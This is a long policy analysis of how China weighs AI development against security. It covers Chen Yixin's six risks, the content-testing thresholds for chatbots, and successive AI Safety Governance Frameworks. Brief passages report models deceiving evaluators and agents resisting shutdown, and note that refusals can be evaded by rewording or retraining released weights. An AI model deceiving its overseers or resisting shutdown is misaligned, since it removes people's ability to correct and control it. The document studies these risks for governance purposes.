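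Zhu argues more generally that leading countries use their advantage in AI to strengthen their strategic position, while dependence makes lagging countries more vulnerable. China's experience supports this, since its developers have had to work under foreign restrictions on advanced chips. But it doesn't follow that faster development always makes China safer. Although domestically made chips protect it against an embargo, a dangerous model runs on them just as well as on imported ones, so self-reliance doesn't reduce the risk that an AI system kills on a mass scale or escapes human direction.

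### Security as a condition of development

The plan lists the coordination of development and security last among its six core principles, after Party leadership, the people's interests, high-quality development, reform, and the balance of market and government. Officials are to consolidate security as the country develops, develop in a secure environment, and prepare better for worst-case scenarios. The guiding philosophy a page earlier keeps economic development as "our central task", so the equal weight Chen describes is less obvious in the plan.

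The plan's drafters applied the principle to AI in a chapter on building a healthy "development ecosystem", within the part on a digital China. That chapter contains the provisions on life-cycle risk management. The plan's separate part on national security covers political security, grain, energy, finance, cybersecurity, food and drugs, and disasters, but doesn't mention AI by name. The Party had placed AI safety under national security in the 2024 Resolution. The move fits the official argument, which presents supervision as something the industry needs in order to grow.

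The official argument makes sense where safety rules make people more willing to buy AI products. The chapter promises rules on whether the developer, operator or user is liable when an AI system causes harm, and on who owns what a system generates. It also promises action against deepfakes, data abuse and privacy breaches. A hospital will hesitate to buy a diagnostic system if nobody knows who pays for a wrong diagnosis, and people who have lost money to a voice-cloning scam will be slower to trust the next AI product.

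The link is weaker for catastrophic risk. A developer that spends months testing whether its model could help someone make a pathogen bears the whole cost of the delay, while the benefit goes to everyone, including its competitors, and its customers may never notice. Avoiding a catastrophe helps the economy over the long run, but the testing doesn't improve the firm's next-quarter results or its host city's growth figures, so someone has to require it.

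Chinese scholars who defend the approach rely mostly on its record so far. In *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, Yao (2025), of Fudan University, calls it "two hands, both strong". He notes that China issued binding rules on generative AI in 2023 while its industry was expanding. By his figures, the country had launched more than 100 large models by early 2024 and now has over 4,500 AI companies and nearly 249 million users of registered generative services. His governance model covers a system's whole life, with security in research and design, different levels of oversight at deployment, and monitoring and emergency response in operation.

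These figures show that an AI industry can grow under regulation. They don't show that the rules helped it grow, and they are weak evidence about the effect of stricter ones. The 2023 rules dealt mainly with content, data and privacy, which Chinese internet companies had long experience handling. A requirement to withhold a leading model until it passed an evaluation for dangerous capabilities would be a much harder test of the theory that development and security support each other.

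The doctrine now has a stronger basis in law. Zhang Linghan, who led one of the unofficial drafts of an AI law, explains that the amended Cybersecurity Law requires cybersecurity work to follow Party leadership and the holistic national security concept. The law's new article on AI gives tasks only to the state, and she reads it as taking both development and security into account.

### Xi's case to a foreign audience

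Xi put the argument to other governments on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance*, made four points:

1. Countries should be open with one another and develop through innovation. They should seize a "rare, historic opportunity", encourage open-source AI and apply the technology across industry.
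2. They should be more aware of risk and keep AI "secure and controllable". This means taking seriously its "inherent and secondary risks", that is, those arising within AI systems and those that follow from their use.
3. They should protect the diversity of civilisations, so that AI doesn't erode the cultures of different countries.
4. They should improve global governance, with an important role for the United Nations and help for developing countries.

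Xi spoke most about safety in his second point, where he called for laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and keep AI always under human control. He had given the Politburo largely the same list fifteen months earlier, and was now recommending it to the world. He then described China's own record in the same two-part form, starting with the growth of the "smart economy", whose core industries he valued at no less than 1 trillion yuan, and moving on to the effort to make AI gallop like a fine horse "with both speed and stability". Near the end he spoke of refining measures "to forestall loss of control", but didn't say what he meant by the phrase.

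The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) keeps all four points but omits the horse and the remark on loss of control. Any summary has to cut something, and this one keeps the sentence on human control. The ministry adds that four other speakers at the opening, the president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand and the UN secretary-general, echoed Xi's proposals. This is the host's account, and guests at an opening ceremony were unlikely to challenge the argument.

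Xi added to his point on safety that countries should jointly oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. This sounds strange from a leader whose own security doctrine covers 20 fields, from politics to the deep sea and data. He named no country, but Chen's article has a similar passage about "certain countries" that turn trade into a security matter, so Xi probably meant foreign limits on technology sales to China.

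A defender can answer the charge of inconsistency by noting that Xi objects to security policies that work by holding others back, which a long list of domestic concerns doesn't necessarily do. That answer is fair but incomplete, because a government that wanted to keep dangerous models or chips from spreading would also have to hold someone back, and Xi offered no way to tell a justified restriction from an overstretched one. His complaint also follows directly from the premise about dependence. If technological weakness is insecurity, then a foreign embargo harms China's security as well as its growth, whatever reason the other government gives.

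### Whether good planning removes the conflict

The official denial of a trade-off between development and security rests partly on how the two terms are qualified. Officials now rarely pair the plain words, and instead speak of high-quality development (高质量发展) and high-level security (高水平安全). An article on the theory page of the People's Daily (2025) presents the first phrase as deepening the idea of development and the second as widening the idea of security. It also cites Xi as saying that technological innovation should both lead high-quality development and guarantee high-level security.

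The adjectives in "high-quality development" and "high-level security" make the theory hard to refute. If a company releases a powerful model that helps criminals attack hospitals, a defender of the theory can say that this was never high-quality development. If regulators delay a harmless model for a year, the defender can say that this wasn't high-level security. The two goals can't conflict under these definitions, because anything that damages one no longer counts as a proper case of the other. But an official still has to decide how much risk a release may carry before it stops being high-quality, and that decision involves the same trade-off between development and security.

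One version of the claim doesn't depend on definitions. Most governments duplicate tests, subsidise weak firms and write vague rules that frighten companies without protecting anyone. Better planning can reduce this waste and deliver more growth and more safety at once, and China's planners may well have a lot of it to remove. But once the tests are efficient and the rules clear, another month of testing means another month without revenue from the model, during which a foreign competitor may move ahead. Joint planning is worth doing because it postpones this trade-off, but it can't eliminate it.

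### When the goals collide anyway

Suppose a Chinese developer is about to release the weights of its best model for anyone to download when its testers find that the model can substantially help someone design a pathogen. Fixing this will take four months, and an American rival will launch in two. An official who wants to go ahead can cite the premise that technological weakness is insecurity, while a colleague who wants to wait can cite the premise that growth needs safe conditions. Both are faithful to the doctrine, but an instruction to pursue both goals doesn't establish which should yield. This is the main logical objection to the official case, and clearer wording of the same principle wouldn't remove it.

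The *People's Daily* article quotes the Politburo's meeting of 29 August 2025, which told officials to hold firmly to the bottom line that development must not come at the expense of security. Taken literally, this rule would make the developer in the example wait. But *anquan* is broad enough to include China's technological independence, so the official who favours release can argue that waiting also harms security. Officials would then have to choose between protection from the model and protection from dependence on foreign ones, and the bottom line doesn't rank these two kinds of security.

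Defenders reply that a fixed ranking would be unwise because the right priority depends on circumstances. The white paper by the State Council Information Office has a heading on the "dynamic balance" (动态平衡) of development and security. In Shanghai, Xi quoted an old saying that a wise man adapts to changes and a man of knowledge "acts by circumstances", then called for precise and effective oversight. Yao concedes that the right balance is hard to strike, because risks could spiral out of control if innovation runs ahead of governance, and poor governance could stifle innovation. The *People's Daily* calls striking this balance a problem that all countries share.

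The official case has some merit. Under a fixed ranking, almost every new technology would be forbidden if safety always came first, while always favoring growth would be reckless. Other governments also promise both innovation and safety, and decide the hard cases one at a time. A ranking fixed in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, would probably have suited the AI of 2026 badly.

But adjusting to circumstances requires knowing when they have changed and what to do then. Monitoring, early warning and emergency response could help with the first, which may be why Xi and the planners keep repeating them. The second would require thresholds, such as a test result that stops a release regardless of what competitors are doing. Chinese planners know how to write such limits. The 15th Five-Year Plan orders officials to observe the "farmland red line" strictly and to keep staple food supplies absolutely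 secure, even though building on farmland would often bring in more money. The plan's AI provisions contain nothing similar. Farmland is much easier to measure than a model's dangerous abilities, and later standards could add limits for AI, but the principle of coordinating development and security doesn't require them.

Until someone writes such limits, the balance depends on whoever judges the circumstances. Under the first of the plan's six principles, that is the Party, which leads "in all areas and at all stages" of economic and social development.

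## The view that political security comes first

Several analysts think the Party balances growth and safety with its own survival in mind, and that Chinese AI policy puts protecting Party rule ahead of protecting people from disaster. Their best recent evidence is an article that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace* (中国网信), the CAC's magazine. Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* gives the article's title, roughly "Build a comprehensive AI security barrier and promote the healthy and orderly development of AI". Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), a Spanish version of a New York Times report, describes the article as the most detailed and most senior account so far of how Beijing sees AI's security risks.

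### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen lists six risks, in this order:

| Risk | What Chen describes | Who or what does the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Political security | Deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts that spread rumours and stir up hostility | "Hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives |
| 2. Cyberattack | Automated discovery of software flaws, and automated attacks that threaten critical infrastructure | Certain states and organisations |
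| 3. Espionage and leaks | AI-assisted collection of state data, trade secrets and personal information | Foreign intelligence agencies, and Chinese users who give sensitive data to foreign AI products |
| 4. Technological monopoly | Trade blacklists, export controls, control of standards, closed software ecosystems | "Relevant countries", which means chiefly the United States |
| 5. Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, unclear liability for automated decisions | The technology itself, and law that lags behind it |
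| 6. Warfare | Algorithms that help armies to sense, judge and strike | Rival militaries |

Five of the six risks involve people using AI to do harm or keeping it from China. The exception is the fifth, which is mainly about how the systems themselves behave, and there Chen's complaint is that law and ethics can't keep up. A ministry that sees the danger this way has obvious work to do on content, data and foreign suppliers, but much less to do about a model that misbehaves when no enemy is involved.

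Chen doesn't mention AI escaping human control in any of the six risks. The Chinese text of that passage in 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) doesn't use the word 失控 ("loss of control") or describe the idea in other terms. He comes closest under cyberattack, where he writes of a new stage of "AI against AI", but states and organisations still direct the attacks. He also names an open-source agent tool nicknamed "Lobster", which became hugely popular in early 2026. He worries that outsiders could use it to take over a user's device, or that it could leak the user's data. He doesn't mention engineered pathogens either.

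Chen's omission of loss of control more likely reflects his job than a taboo on the subject. Most of his list consists of things that spies and subversives do. Xi had spoken of preventing loss of control in July, and *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), a Xinhua commentary on that speech, warns that AI out of control could turn against human welfare. Like Chen's other signed articles, this one is better evidence of his ministry's fears than of how the whole government ranks risks.

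Even Chen hasn't always listed the risks in the same order. Liu reports in *From AI to to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure* that Chen, in an earlier article for the same magazine on digital security in general, called the vulnerability of critical infrastructure to attack "our biggest hidden risk". Rumours were then the most prevalent hazard, which doesn't mean the most serious. Either he ranks political security higher now that anyone can generate a convincing video, or he doesn't always list the most serious risk first.

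### Why a deepfake counts as a security threat

Chen explains the urgency partly by the scale of AI use. By June 2026, more than 500 million people in China were using AI products, which processed over 140 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models work with) a day. He also argues that hostile forces can now produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk, which directly threatens "political, institutional and ideological security" (China Daily's translation, in *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026).

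Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, gave the New York Times the example of a fake announcement by Xi that people believe, causing chaos before officials can deny it. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, describes a slower scenario in which networks of AI accounts post persuasive, varied and apparently human comments at industrial scale until the Party no longer leads public opinion.

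Chan's case would worry any government, because a fake order from a head of state could cause a bank run or a stampede. Cowhig's case is more specific to a one-party state. In a country with open political argument, mass-produced comments are a nuisance and perhaps a danger to elections. But the Party defines its own leading position as the core of political security, so it considers losing the argument a security harm even if every comment is true. Chen's category covers both cases, and he doesn't distinguish between protecting the public from lies and protecting the Party from criticism.

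### Party leadership as the first remedy

Chen begins his remedies with the Party's overall leadership, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅 強調「堅持黨的全面領導」*. The Party is to manage the internet and manage data, and to turn its leadership into effective AI governance. Six other remedies follow:

- cooperation across departments, with AI security built into security work in other fields;
- a supervision platform with monitoring and early warning, and regular guidance on risks;
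- research on chips, software and the basic principles of AI;
- better law;
- public mobilisation;
- international cooperation.

Party leadership comes first in official texts on many subjects, so its position here would mean little by itself. The claim to manage data is more specific, since it gives a political body authority over the material developers use to build models. But some of the other remedies would be useful against any hazard. China Daily reports that Chen wants specific laws on AI research, development, application and oversight, and a law on research could apply to a dangerous model before its release. Zaobao adds that he wants scientific study of the latent risks of emerging technologies, which could cover loss of control if someone chose to include it.

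Chen had also become a little more attentive to supervision since the spring. His April article left out Xi's call to supervise AI, but the opening of his September article, printed in Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026), includes it in a quotation from Xi.

Local officials have been receiving a similar message. In September 2026 a Shanghai Party propaganda journal published Ding Botao's *坚持党的领导 统筹推进人工智能高质量发展和精细化治理*, an explainer on the city's new AI policy. Ding, deputy head of an institute at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, calls Party leadership the fundamental guarantee of AI development and governance. He counts ideology among the things AI affects, but most of his reasons for Party leadership are practical. He argues that the market alone can't quickly solve China's shortage of advanced chips and core algorithms, and that only the Party can make departments and districts work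 together. Shanghai has put both AI development and AI governance under a leading group for the AI *industry*. In this text, "Party leadership" is at least as much a way to get things built as a way to suppress dissent.

### Analysts who see the Party's security first

Greitens's view that regime security lies at the heart of the doctrine concerns national security as a whole. Rogier Creemers, who teaches modern Chinese studies at Leiden University, applied a similar view to AI in April 2024. He wrote in Arcesati and Creemers's *Chinese Assessments of AI* that risk management is "a first priority" in China's approach to new technology, particularly where undesirable content or other threats to "regime integrity" are at stake. He placed growth next. He drew on four translated texts by academics, a state research institute and government officials. None of them is a regulation, so his conclusion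 needs support from the rules themselves.

*China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, describes Chen as viewing AI risk in his September article mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry. This broader reading fits the six items better than a simple "Party first" reading, because most of the items would also worry a democracy's security service.

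Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, drew the sharpest conclusion. The article appeared shortly before American and Chinese officials were due to discuss AI, and Gao told the New York Times that Beijing was entering those talks with rivalry in mind rather than a shared humanitarian mission. He took the article as a signal to companies at home and abroad that China would never give up data sovereignty or political security for an international agreement on AI safety. Chen does not say this in his six risks, and he lists international cooperation among his remedies. But the limit Gao describes would still allow cooperation on anything that doesn't affect the Party's control of information. Under that limit, China could accept a channel for reporting incidents, but it would be much less likely to accept an agreement that let foreign inspectors examine how a Chinese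 model handles political questions.

The pairing of AI with political security also predates Chen's article. On 30 May 2023, Xi chaired the Central National Security Commission meeting that first called for better security governance of AI. *AI in China* (2023), an Associated Press report in The Christian Science Monitor, quotes the Xinhua readout, in which the sentence containing that call begins by urging "dedicated efforts to safeguard political security". Members were told to prepare for "worst-case and extreme scenarios".

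Coincidentally, hundreds of scientists and executives published a statement that same day ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The contrast is striking, but the readout proves less than it suggests. It lists two tasks side by side without giving AI's threat to political security as the reason AI matters, and its worst-case language covers national security in general. The sentence shows that the country's top security body took up AI as a governance problem alongside its first concern, but what officials then did about AI is better evidence of their priorities.

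### What a chatbot has to pass

Six weeks after the Commission met, the CAC and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The work had begun before the meeting, since the CAC published a draft in April. According to Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, the rules require every generative AI product offered to the public to respect "core socialist values", the Party's official list of civic and political virtues. Providers may not let their products incite people to undermine national sovereignty or damage the country's image.

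Providers must also file their algorithms with the cyberspace authorities, who review them before launch. In a Financial Times article that also appeared in Arabic as *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين* (2026) ("What the West has not understood about AI safety in China"), Sacks writes that this review mainly checks whether a model meets China's censorship requirements. Her concession carries extra weight because the article argues against the Party-first view.

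The trigger for filing supports the same reading. The Measures require a security assessment and an algorithm filing from services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" (舆论属性或者社会动员能力), a phrase from older internet rules. A model comes under this duty because of its potential to sway or organise the public. A developer that keeps a model in-house and offers the public no service based on it falls outside the Measures, however capable the model is.

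The tests come from TC260-003, a February 2024 technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee. It names 31 risks in five groups and sets a minimum number of test questions for each. Arcesati, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, described such specifications in 2024 as meant, among other things, to stop chatbots from returning politically undesirable information. The document was the basis for GB/T 45654, the national standard that has applied since November 2025.

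| Group, in the document's order | Risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that violates core socialist values | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as theft of trade secrets | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of individual rights, such as privacy and reputation | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unreliable output in sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 | 20 | 40 |

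The whole question bank must hold at least 2,000 questions, so developers have some freedom beyond these minimums. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. A separate bank of at least 500 questions covers things the model should refuse to answer, all from the first two groups, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those sampled. Another 500 cover things it should not refuse, including questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, and it may refuse no more than 5% of these. To pass, a model therefore has to discuss politics acceptably rather than avoid the subject.

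Three to seven of the 31 risks are political, depending on how strictly one counts. Three are direct threats to the state: incitement to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism or damage to social stability. Four others in the same group can also include political speech. They are extremism, ethnic hatred, "false and harmful information" and anything else the law forbids. The eighth risk in the group is violence and obscenity.

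None of the 31 listed risks explicitly covers weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous behaviour by the model. A request for help with a bomb could fall under harm to national security, and a careful developer would presumably test for it, but the document doesn't require any test questions about it. Its general advice on such long-term dangers was separate from the list.

These numbers are the best evidence for the view that political security comes first, because companies have to act on them. A regulator can tell a developer exactly how often its chatbot may fail on political content, but there was no figure to enforce for pathogens. But the table also complicates the view, because discrimination has more items than core socialist values, with the same minimum for each item, and more than half of the 31 risks have little to do with the Party. Chinese regulators seem to have considered what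 could go wrong when a chatbot talks to the public, with politics first on the list, rather than what a very capable system could do.

### What the CAC has punished

Enforcement has reached well beyond politics. In April 2025 the CAC began a campaign against the misuse of AI, and in June it reported that the first phase had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed some 960,000 pieces of content. The first phase's targets included apps that generate fake nude images, tools that clone a person's face or voice without consent, and services that had not registered. The second phase targeted rumours, pornography, impersonation and automated accounts.

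Most of this protects ordinary people from fraud and humiliation, and a government interested only in its own survival would have had less reason to do it. But the public record probably understates political control. A developer whose model criticises the Party is likely to fail its tests and fix the model before launch, leaving nothing to punish publicly. Fake nudes and cloned voices, by contrast, reach the public through small, often unregistered products, and enforcement against them makes news.

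There is no sign that the campaign included action over dangerous capabilities. This is weak evidence of how seriously officials took them, because neither the 2023 Measures nor the standard set companies a specific test for such capabilities.

### Could the same tests catch a dangerous model?

Defenders of the Chinese approach can point out that a developer must already document its model, test it and satisfy a regulator before releasing it to the public, which is more than many countries demand. A system built to protect the Party could also come to protect the public because, as Ng points out, the CAC could add questions on biological weapons without a new law. This is the strongest practical reply to the Party-first view.

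Adding the questions would be easy, but the pass marks would have to change. Under the 90% rule, a model can give 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass. Even on questions it should refuse, it can answer 15 in a sample of 300. These limits are sensible for insults or clumsy accounts of history, where each answer does little harm and filters can catch some of them. They are far too loose for instructions to build a pathogen, because one complete answer to the wrong person may be enough to cause serious harm.

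Question banks also measure what a model will say, not what it can do. A model that refuses to discuss a virus may still contain detailed information about it, and users can often get around a refusal by rewording the request. If the developer has released the model's weights, users can also retrain it to stop refusing. To test for dangerous capabilities, evaluators have experts try hard to extract help from the model, or give it tools and a long task and see how far it gets. The CAC's reviewers know how to judge a paragraph about Tiananmen, but judging a laboratory protocol takes different expertise.

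The existing system is least suited to loss of control. The duty to file begins when a developer offers a service to the public, but a model could copy itself or attack another computer while it is still being trained. With better thresholds and expert testers, the content system could become a reasonable check on misuse, but an effective check on loss of control would also need a new legal trigger. Chen's proposed laws on research could supply that trigger, but the standard can't because it is written for products that are about to launch.

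### Samm Sacks's case against a purely Party-protection reading

In an article published on 17 November 2026, Sacks objects to a claim she often hears from Western commentators, that American safety researchers want to protect humanity while China cares only about protecting the Communist Party. She says opponents of new safeguards in the United States use this claim as an excuse to block them. She accepts that Party control and censorship are central to Chinese AI regulation, and quotes Chen's September article as proof, but she argues that the claim leaves out too much.

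Much of what this view leaves out began with some public harm. After the technology company Baidu launched a fleet of driverless taxis in Wuhan, taxi drivers protested that it threatened their living, which drew the leadership's attention. Courts in several parts of China have ruled for workers who sued after losing their jobs to AI. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court held that makers and sellers of AI systems can be liable when those systems injure people or damage their property. Academics with government links have proposed going further by making the provider prove it wasn't responsible.

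Sacks's most telling example is a new regulation on companion chatbots, which can draw vulnerable users towards self-harm or suicide. Many Chinese technology firms told her during a visit in the summer of 2026 that they were worried about complying, and some pulled their AI agents from app stores rather than risk a breach. The rule has a commercial cost, and the harm it targets has no obvious connection to the Party's hold on power. Sacks says some Chinese rules go further than their Western counterparts, and this may well be one of them.

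A defender of the Party-first view could reply that protecting taxi drivers and lonely teenagers also protects the Party. Sacks provides part of this argument when she explains that Chinese rules often follow incidents because, to keep its authority, the Party needs to appear responsive to the public. But if every popular measure counts as regime protection, no safety rule could count as evidence against the view. The same argument would also show that elected governments regulate only to win votes.

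The narrower version can be tested. If the Party acts on public anger, it should move quickly on harms with visible victims and slowly on those that don't yet have any. Taxi drivers can block a road and parents can complain about a chatbot, but nobody has yet lost a relative to a pathogen designed with a Chinese model, so the public is not pressing officials to act on catastrophic risk. Waiting for the first incident would be a terrible way to regulate that risk, but to act earlier, officials would have to be persuaded by experts or by accidents abroad.

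The Party's own interests could persuade them too. An epidemic or a runaway system would threaten its rule far more than an offensive chatbot would. The leadership knows this from COVID-19, and Chen himself was sent to Wuhan in early 2020 to help oversee the response. Officials can therefore put political security first and still guard against catastrophe, but that priority affects which precautions they find easy. Testing a model in private carries no political risk for the Party, while publishing a serious failure, or letting outsiders investigate one, could embarrass it.

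Sacks cites a September 2026 frontier risk report, linked to the CAC, as evidence that Chinese authorities have begun to look ahead. The report covers catastrophic loss of control over superintelligent AI.

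## The view that catastrophic risk now has a place in the frame

The frontier risk report of September 2026 suggests that the CAC cares about more than what chatbots say. According to Sacks, it covers loss of control over superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any person, as well as attacks on power, transport and health systems. It calls for evaluations before deployment, then monitoring and verification. She writes that at first glance it could pass for an American or European safety memo. She doesn't mention any company that must run the evaluations or any result that should stop a release, and a report of this kind creates no legal duty.

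Several researchers think documents like this one give catastrophic risk a real place in Chinese policy. Their view requires only that officials have begun to plan for this risk, not that they put it first.

### Why the doctrine has room for it

The breadth of the national security concept makes it easier to argue for planning for AI accidents, though critics usually treat it as a weakness because 20 fields compete for the same officials' attention. An official who wants to plan for a runaway AI system doesn't first have to persuade colleagues that an accident with no enemy behind it is a matter of national security. AI is already one of the 20 fields, officials are already expected to prepare for the worst case under the doctrine, and the state already has an emergency system built for earthquakes and epidemics. A doctrine limited to armies and spies would have no obvious place for such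 an accident.

Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, makes this argument from within the doctrine in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*. He starts from "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维), the Party's term for planning backwards from the worst outcome, and asks what an AI "Chernobyl" would look like. He argues that existing research treats AI as an ordinary social risk, focusing on controlling the process and the result while neglecting who creates the risk and how the result affects the future. His remedies include familiar safety engineering measures, such as safety thresholds, worst-case planning and enough redundancy for a system to survive a failure. A doctoral student's article does not commit anyone to this view. It also shows a drawback of defining risk broadly, since Weng counts AI's energy use among the dangers to later generations.

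Security scholars in Beijing have approached catastrophic AI risk through misuse. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, in *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026), collects six essays on what terrorists and criminal gangs might do with frontier AI. One, by Sun Chenghao, is about terrorists' use of highly capable language models, and another is about whether China and the United States can contain the danger. The collection grew out of talks in Munich in February 2026 with the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation. Its introduction discusses how to balance innovation against the prevention of misuse, which applies the official pairing of development and security to terrorism. The contributors could therefore raise the danger without departing from the doctrine.

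Writing from outside China, Sheehan and Singer (2025) find in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that Chinese technical experts and policy advisers are increasingly concerned about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, told Reuters that "Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks" but differ over how to frame and prioritise them, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligent AI to end in human extinction unless developers stop, has collected encouraging statements by Chinese leaders in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Because the memo set out to find promising signals, it is weak evidence about Beijing's priorities. The documents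 that officials and companies work from are a better test, since leaders can easily make statements without acting on them.

### Three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the most useful of these documents because TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, has published a new edition each September for three years, which makes changes easy to see. TC260 works under the CAC's guidance, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* points out that the yearly updates help the CAC keep its influence over AI policy. A new edition therefore isn't in itself a sign of growing alarm.

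| Version | Where the worst case stands | Countermeasure | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Last in a long list, among the ethical risks | Emergency controls on AI in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive fields | Developers, service providers and users |
| 2.0, September 2025 | Apparently still with the ethical risks, now in a third group for wider effects on society | A principle of preventing loss of control, and a call for consensus on a joint response | All parties together |
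| 3.0, September 2026 | Agents and robots have separate entries among the risks of application; analyses of real cases cover refusal to shut down | Agent identities, minimal permissions, human approval of high-risk actions | Companies at every stage, with outside testers and regulators checking them |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) doesn't rule out that future AI might acquire outside resources by itself, replicate, become self-aware, seek power and compete with humans for control. China Media Project calls this the "final flourish" on a list of mostly familiar problems, such as criminal use, leaked state secrets, hallucination and discrimination. A warning that AI could upset traditional ideas about employment, childbirth and education comes just before it. The framework seems to group the risk of AI competing with humans for control with changing morals,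 far from the technical faults that might lead to it.

The 2024 countermeasure doesn't match the danger either. Emergency controls in a ministry or a power station are sensible, but they do little about a model that has already copied itself to a server elsewhere. A more promising proposal was to register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacity passed a threshold, though TC260 gave no figure for it.

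The 2025 version adds a more worrying scenario, in which AI undergoes a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it acquires resources and replicates, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), an earlier version of the Reuters story. If capabilities grow gradually, testers can monitor the danger and tighten the rules as they go. But a careful regulator who thinks a leap is possible would put safeguards in place beforehand, because the first warning may come too late to use.

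The same version added a governance principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website explained that the principle guards against risks to human survival and development, and described a scenario of "AI breaking loose". The commentary is not binding, but the regulator published it, and it is clearly not about offensive chatbots. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that the CAC is considering catastrophic risk in the strict sense.

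Framework 2.0 is also fairly direct about weapons. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, cite its warning about losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Sheehan and Singer take that passage as official recognition that models inevitably absorb knowledge with both civilian and military uses during training. The framework is much vaguer about the remedy. It calls for consensus on handling loss of control together, but that call gives developers nothing specific to do. The system for grading risk was a better start, because it considers a model's level of intelligence as well as its scale and the setting in which people use it.

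TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. The official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), gives the framework's guiding principle as strengthening awareness of risk and ensuring that AI is secure and controllable, as Xi had put it in July. The short notice doesn't mention loss of control. A commentary on the Korean news site OhmyNews (2026) gives more detail. In it, Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, explains that agents and robots get their own entries because an agent's computation in cyberspace now carries over into the physical world.

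OhmyNews compares an appendix on agents to a personnel policy. Under it, an organisation gives each agent an identity and only the permissions its job needs, and a person must approve high-risk actions. When an agent is taken out of service, the organisation revokes its credentials and stops any processes it has left running. These rules would make agents easier to trace and stop. They would work less well against the models in the Framework's own case analyses, which deceived their evaluators and refused orders to shut down. Such models may also deceive the people who approve their actions.

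Still, this is a real change from 2024. The first version put the danger in an indefinite future and linked it to AI self-awareness, which made it easy to dismiss as science fiction. The third version discusses things models have done. According to Sacks, the committee wrote it partly in response to recent incidents, including agents resisting shutdown.

Catastrophic risk has not displaced other concerns, though. OhmyNews finds that version 3.0 covers the disaster scenarios that American politicians discuss, and also threats to ideological security, "cognitive warfare", the loss of cultural diversity and AI's effect on carbon targets. Version 3.0 also classifies foreign export controls that cut China's supply chain as an *inherent* safety risk of AI, alongside flaws in AI systems themselves, although an embargo isn't inherent in a model in any ordinary sense.

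Officials have been fairly open about how much testing still has to be set up. Li Yangchun, of a research academy that helped to draft version 3.0, told state television that companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results and regulators would make spot checks. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), which reprints the report, also quotes Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, who said that regular professional testing still had to be added for safety guardrails, poisoned training data and hidden backdoors. If testers don't yet check guardrails routinely, they probably don't check routinely for deception or self-replication either.

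The Framework is also useful to China abroad. A day after its release, reporters asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about American researchers' warnings of extinction. He pointed to version 3.0 and called for prompt safeguards against AI "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). With talks between Xi and Trump approaching, Beijing had a diplomatic reason to look responsible. Beijing may also be sincerely concerned, but the diplomatic motive makes the timing of the announcement weaker evidence of that.

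### The rules for agents

The guidelines on AI agents have more administrative weight because the CAC, the NDRC and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued them jointly on 8 May 2026. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes them as the first Chinese policy to treat agents as a separate subject of governance. Earlier rules had treated agents as one more application of language models.

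The guidelines' list of risks, as reported by The Straits Times, puts "operational loss of control" after data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities. Developers must improve at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and users keep the final say over its autonomous decisions. This is more practical than anything in the first two Frameworks, because an engineer can build a way to block an agent. But the guidelines require only improvement, so a developer whose agent fails to stop on command half the time could comply by reducing that to a third of the time.

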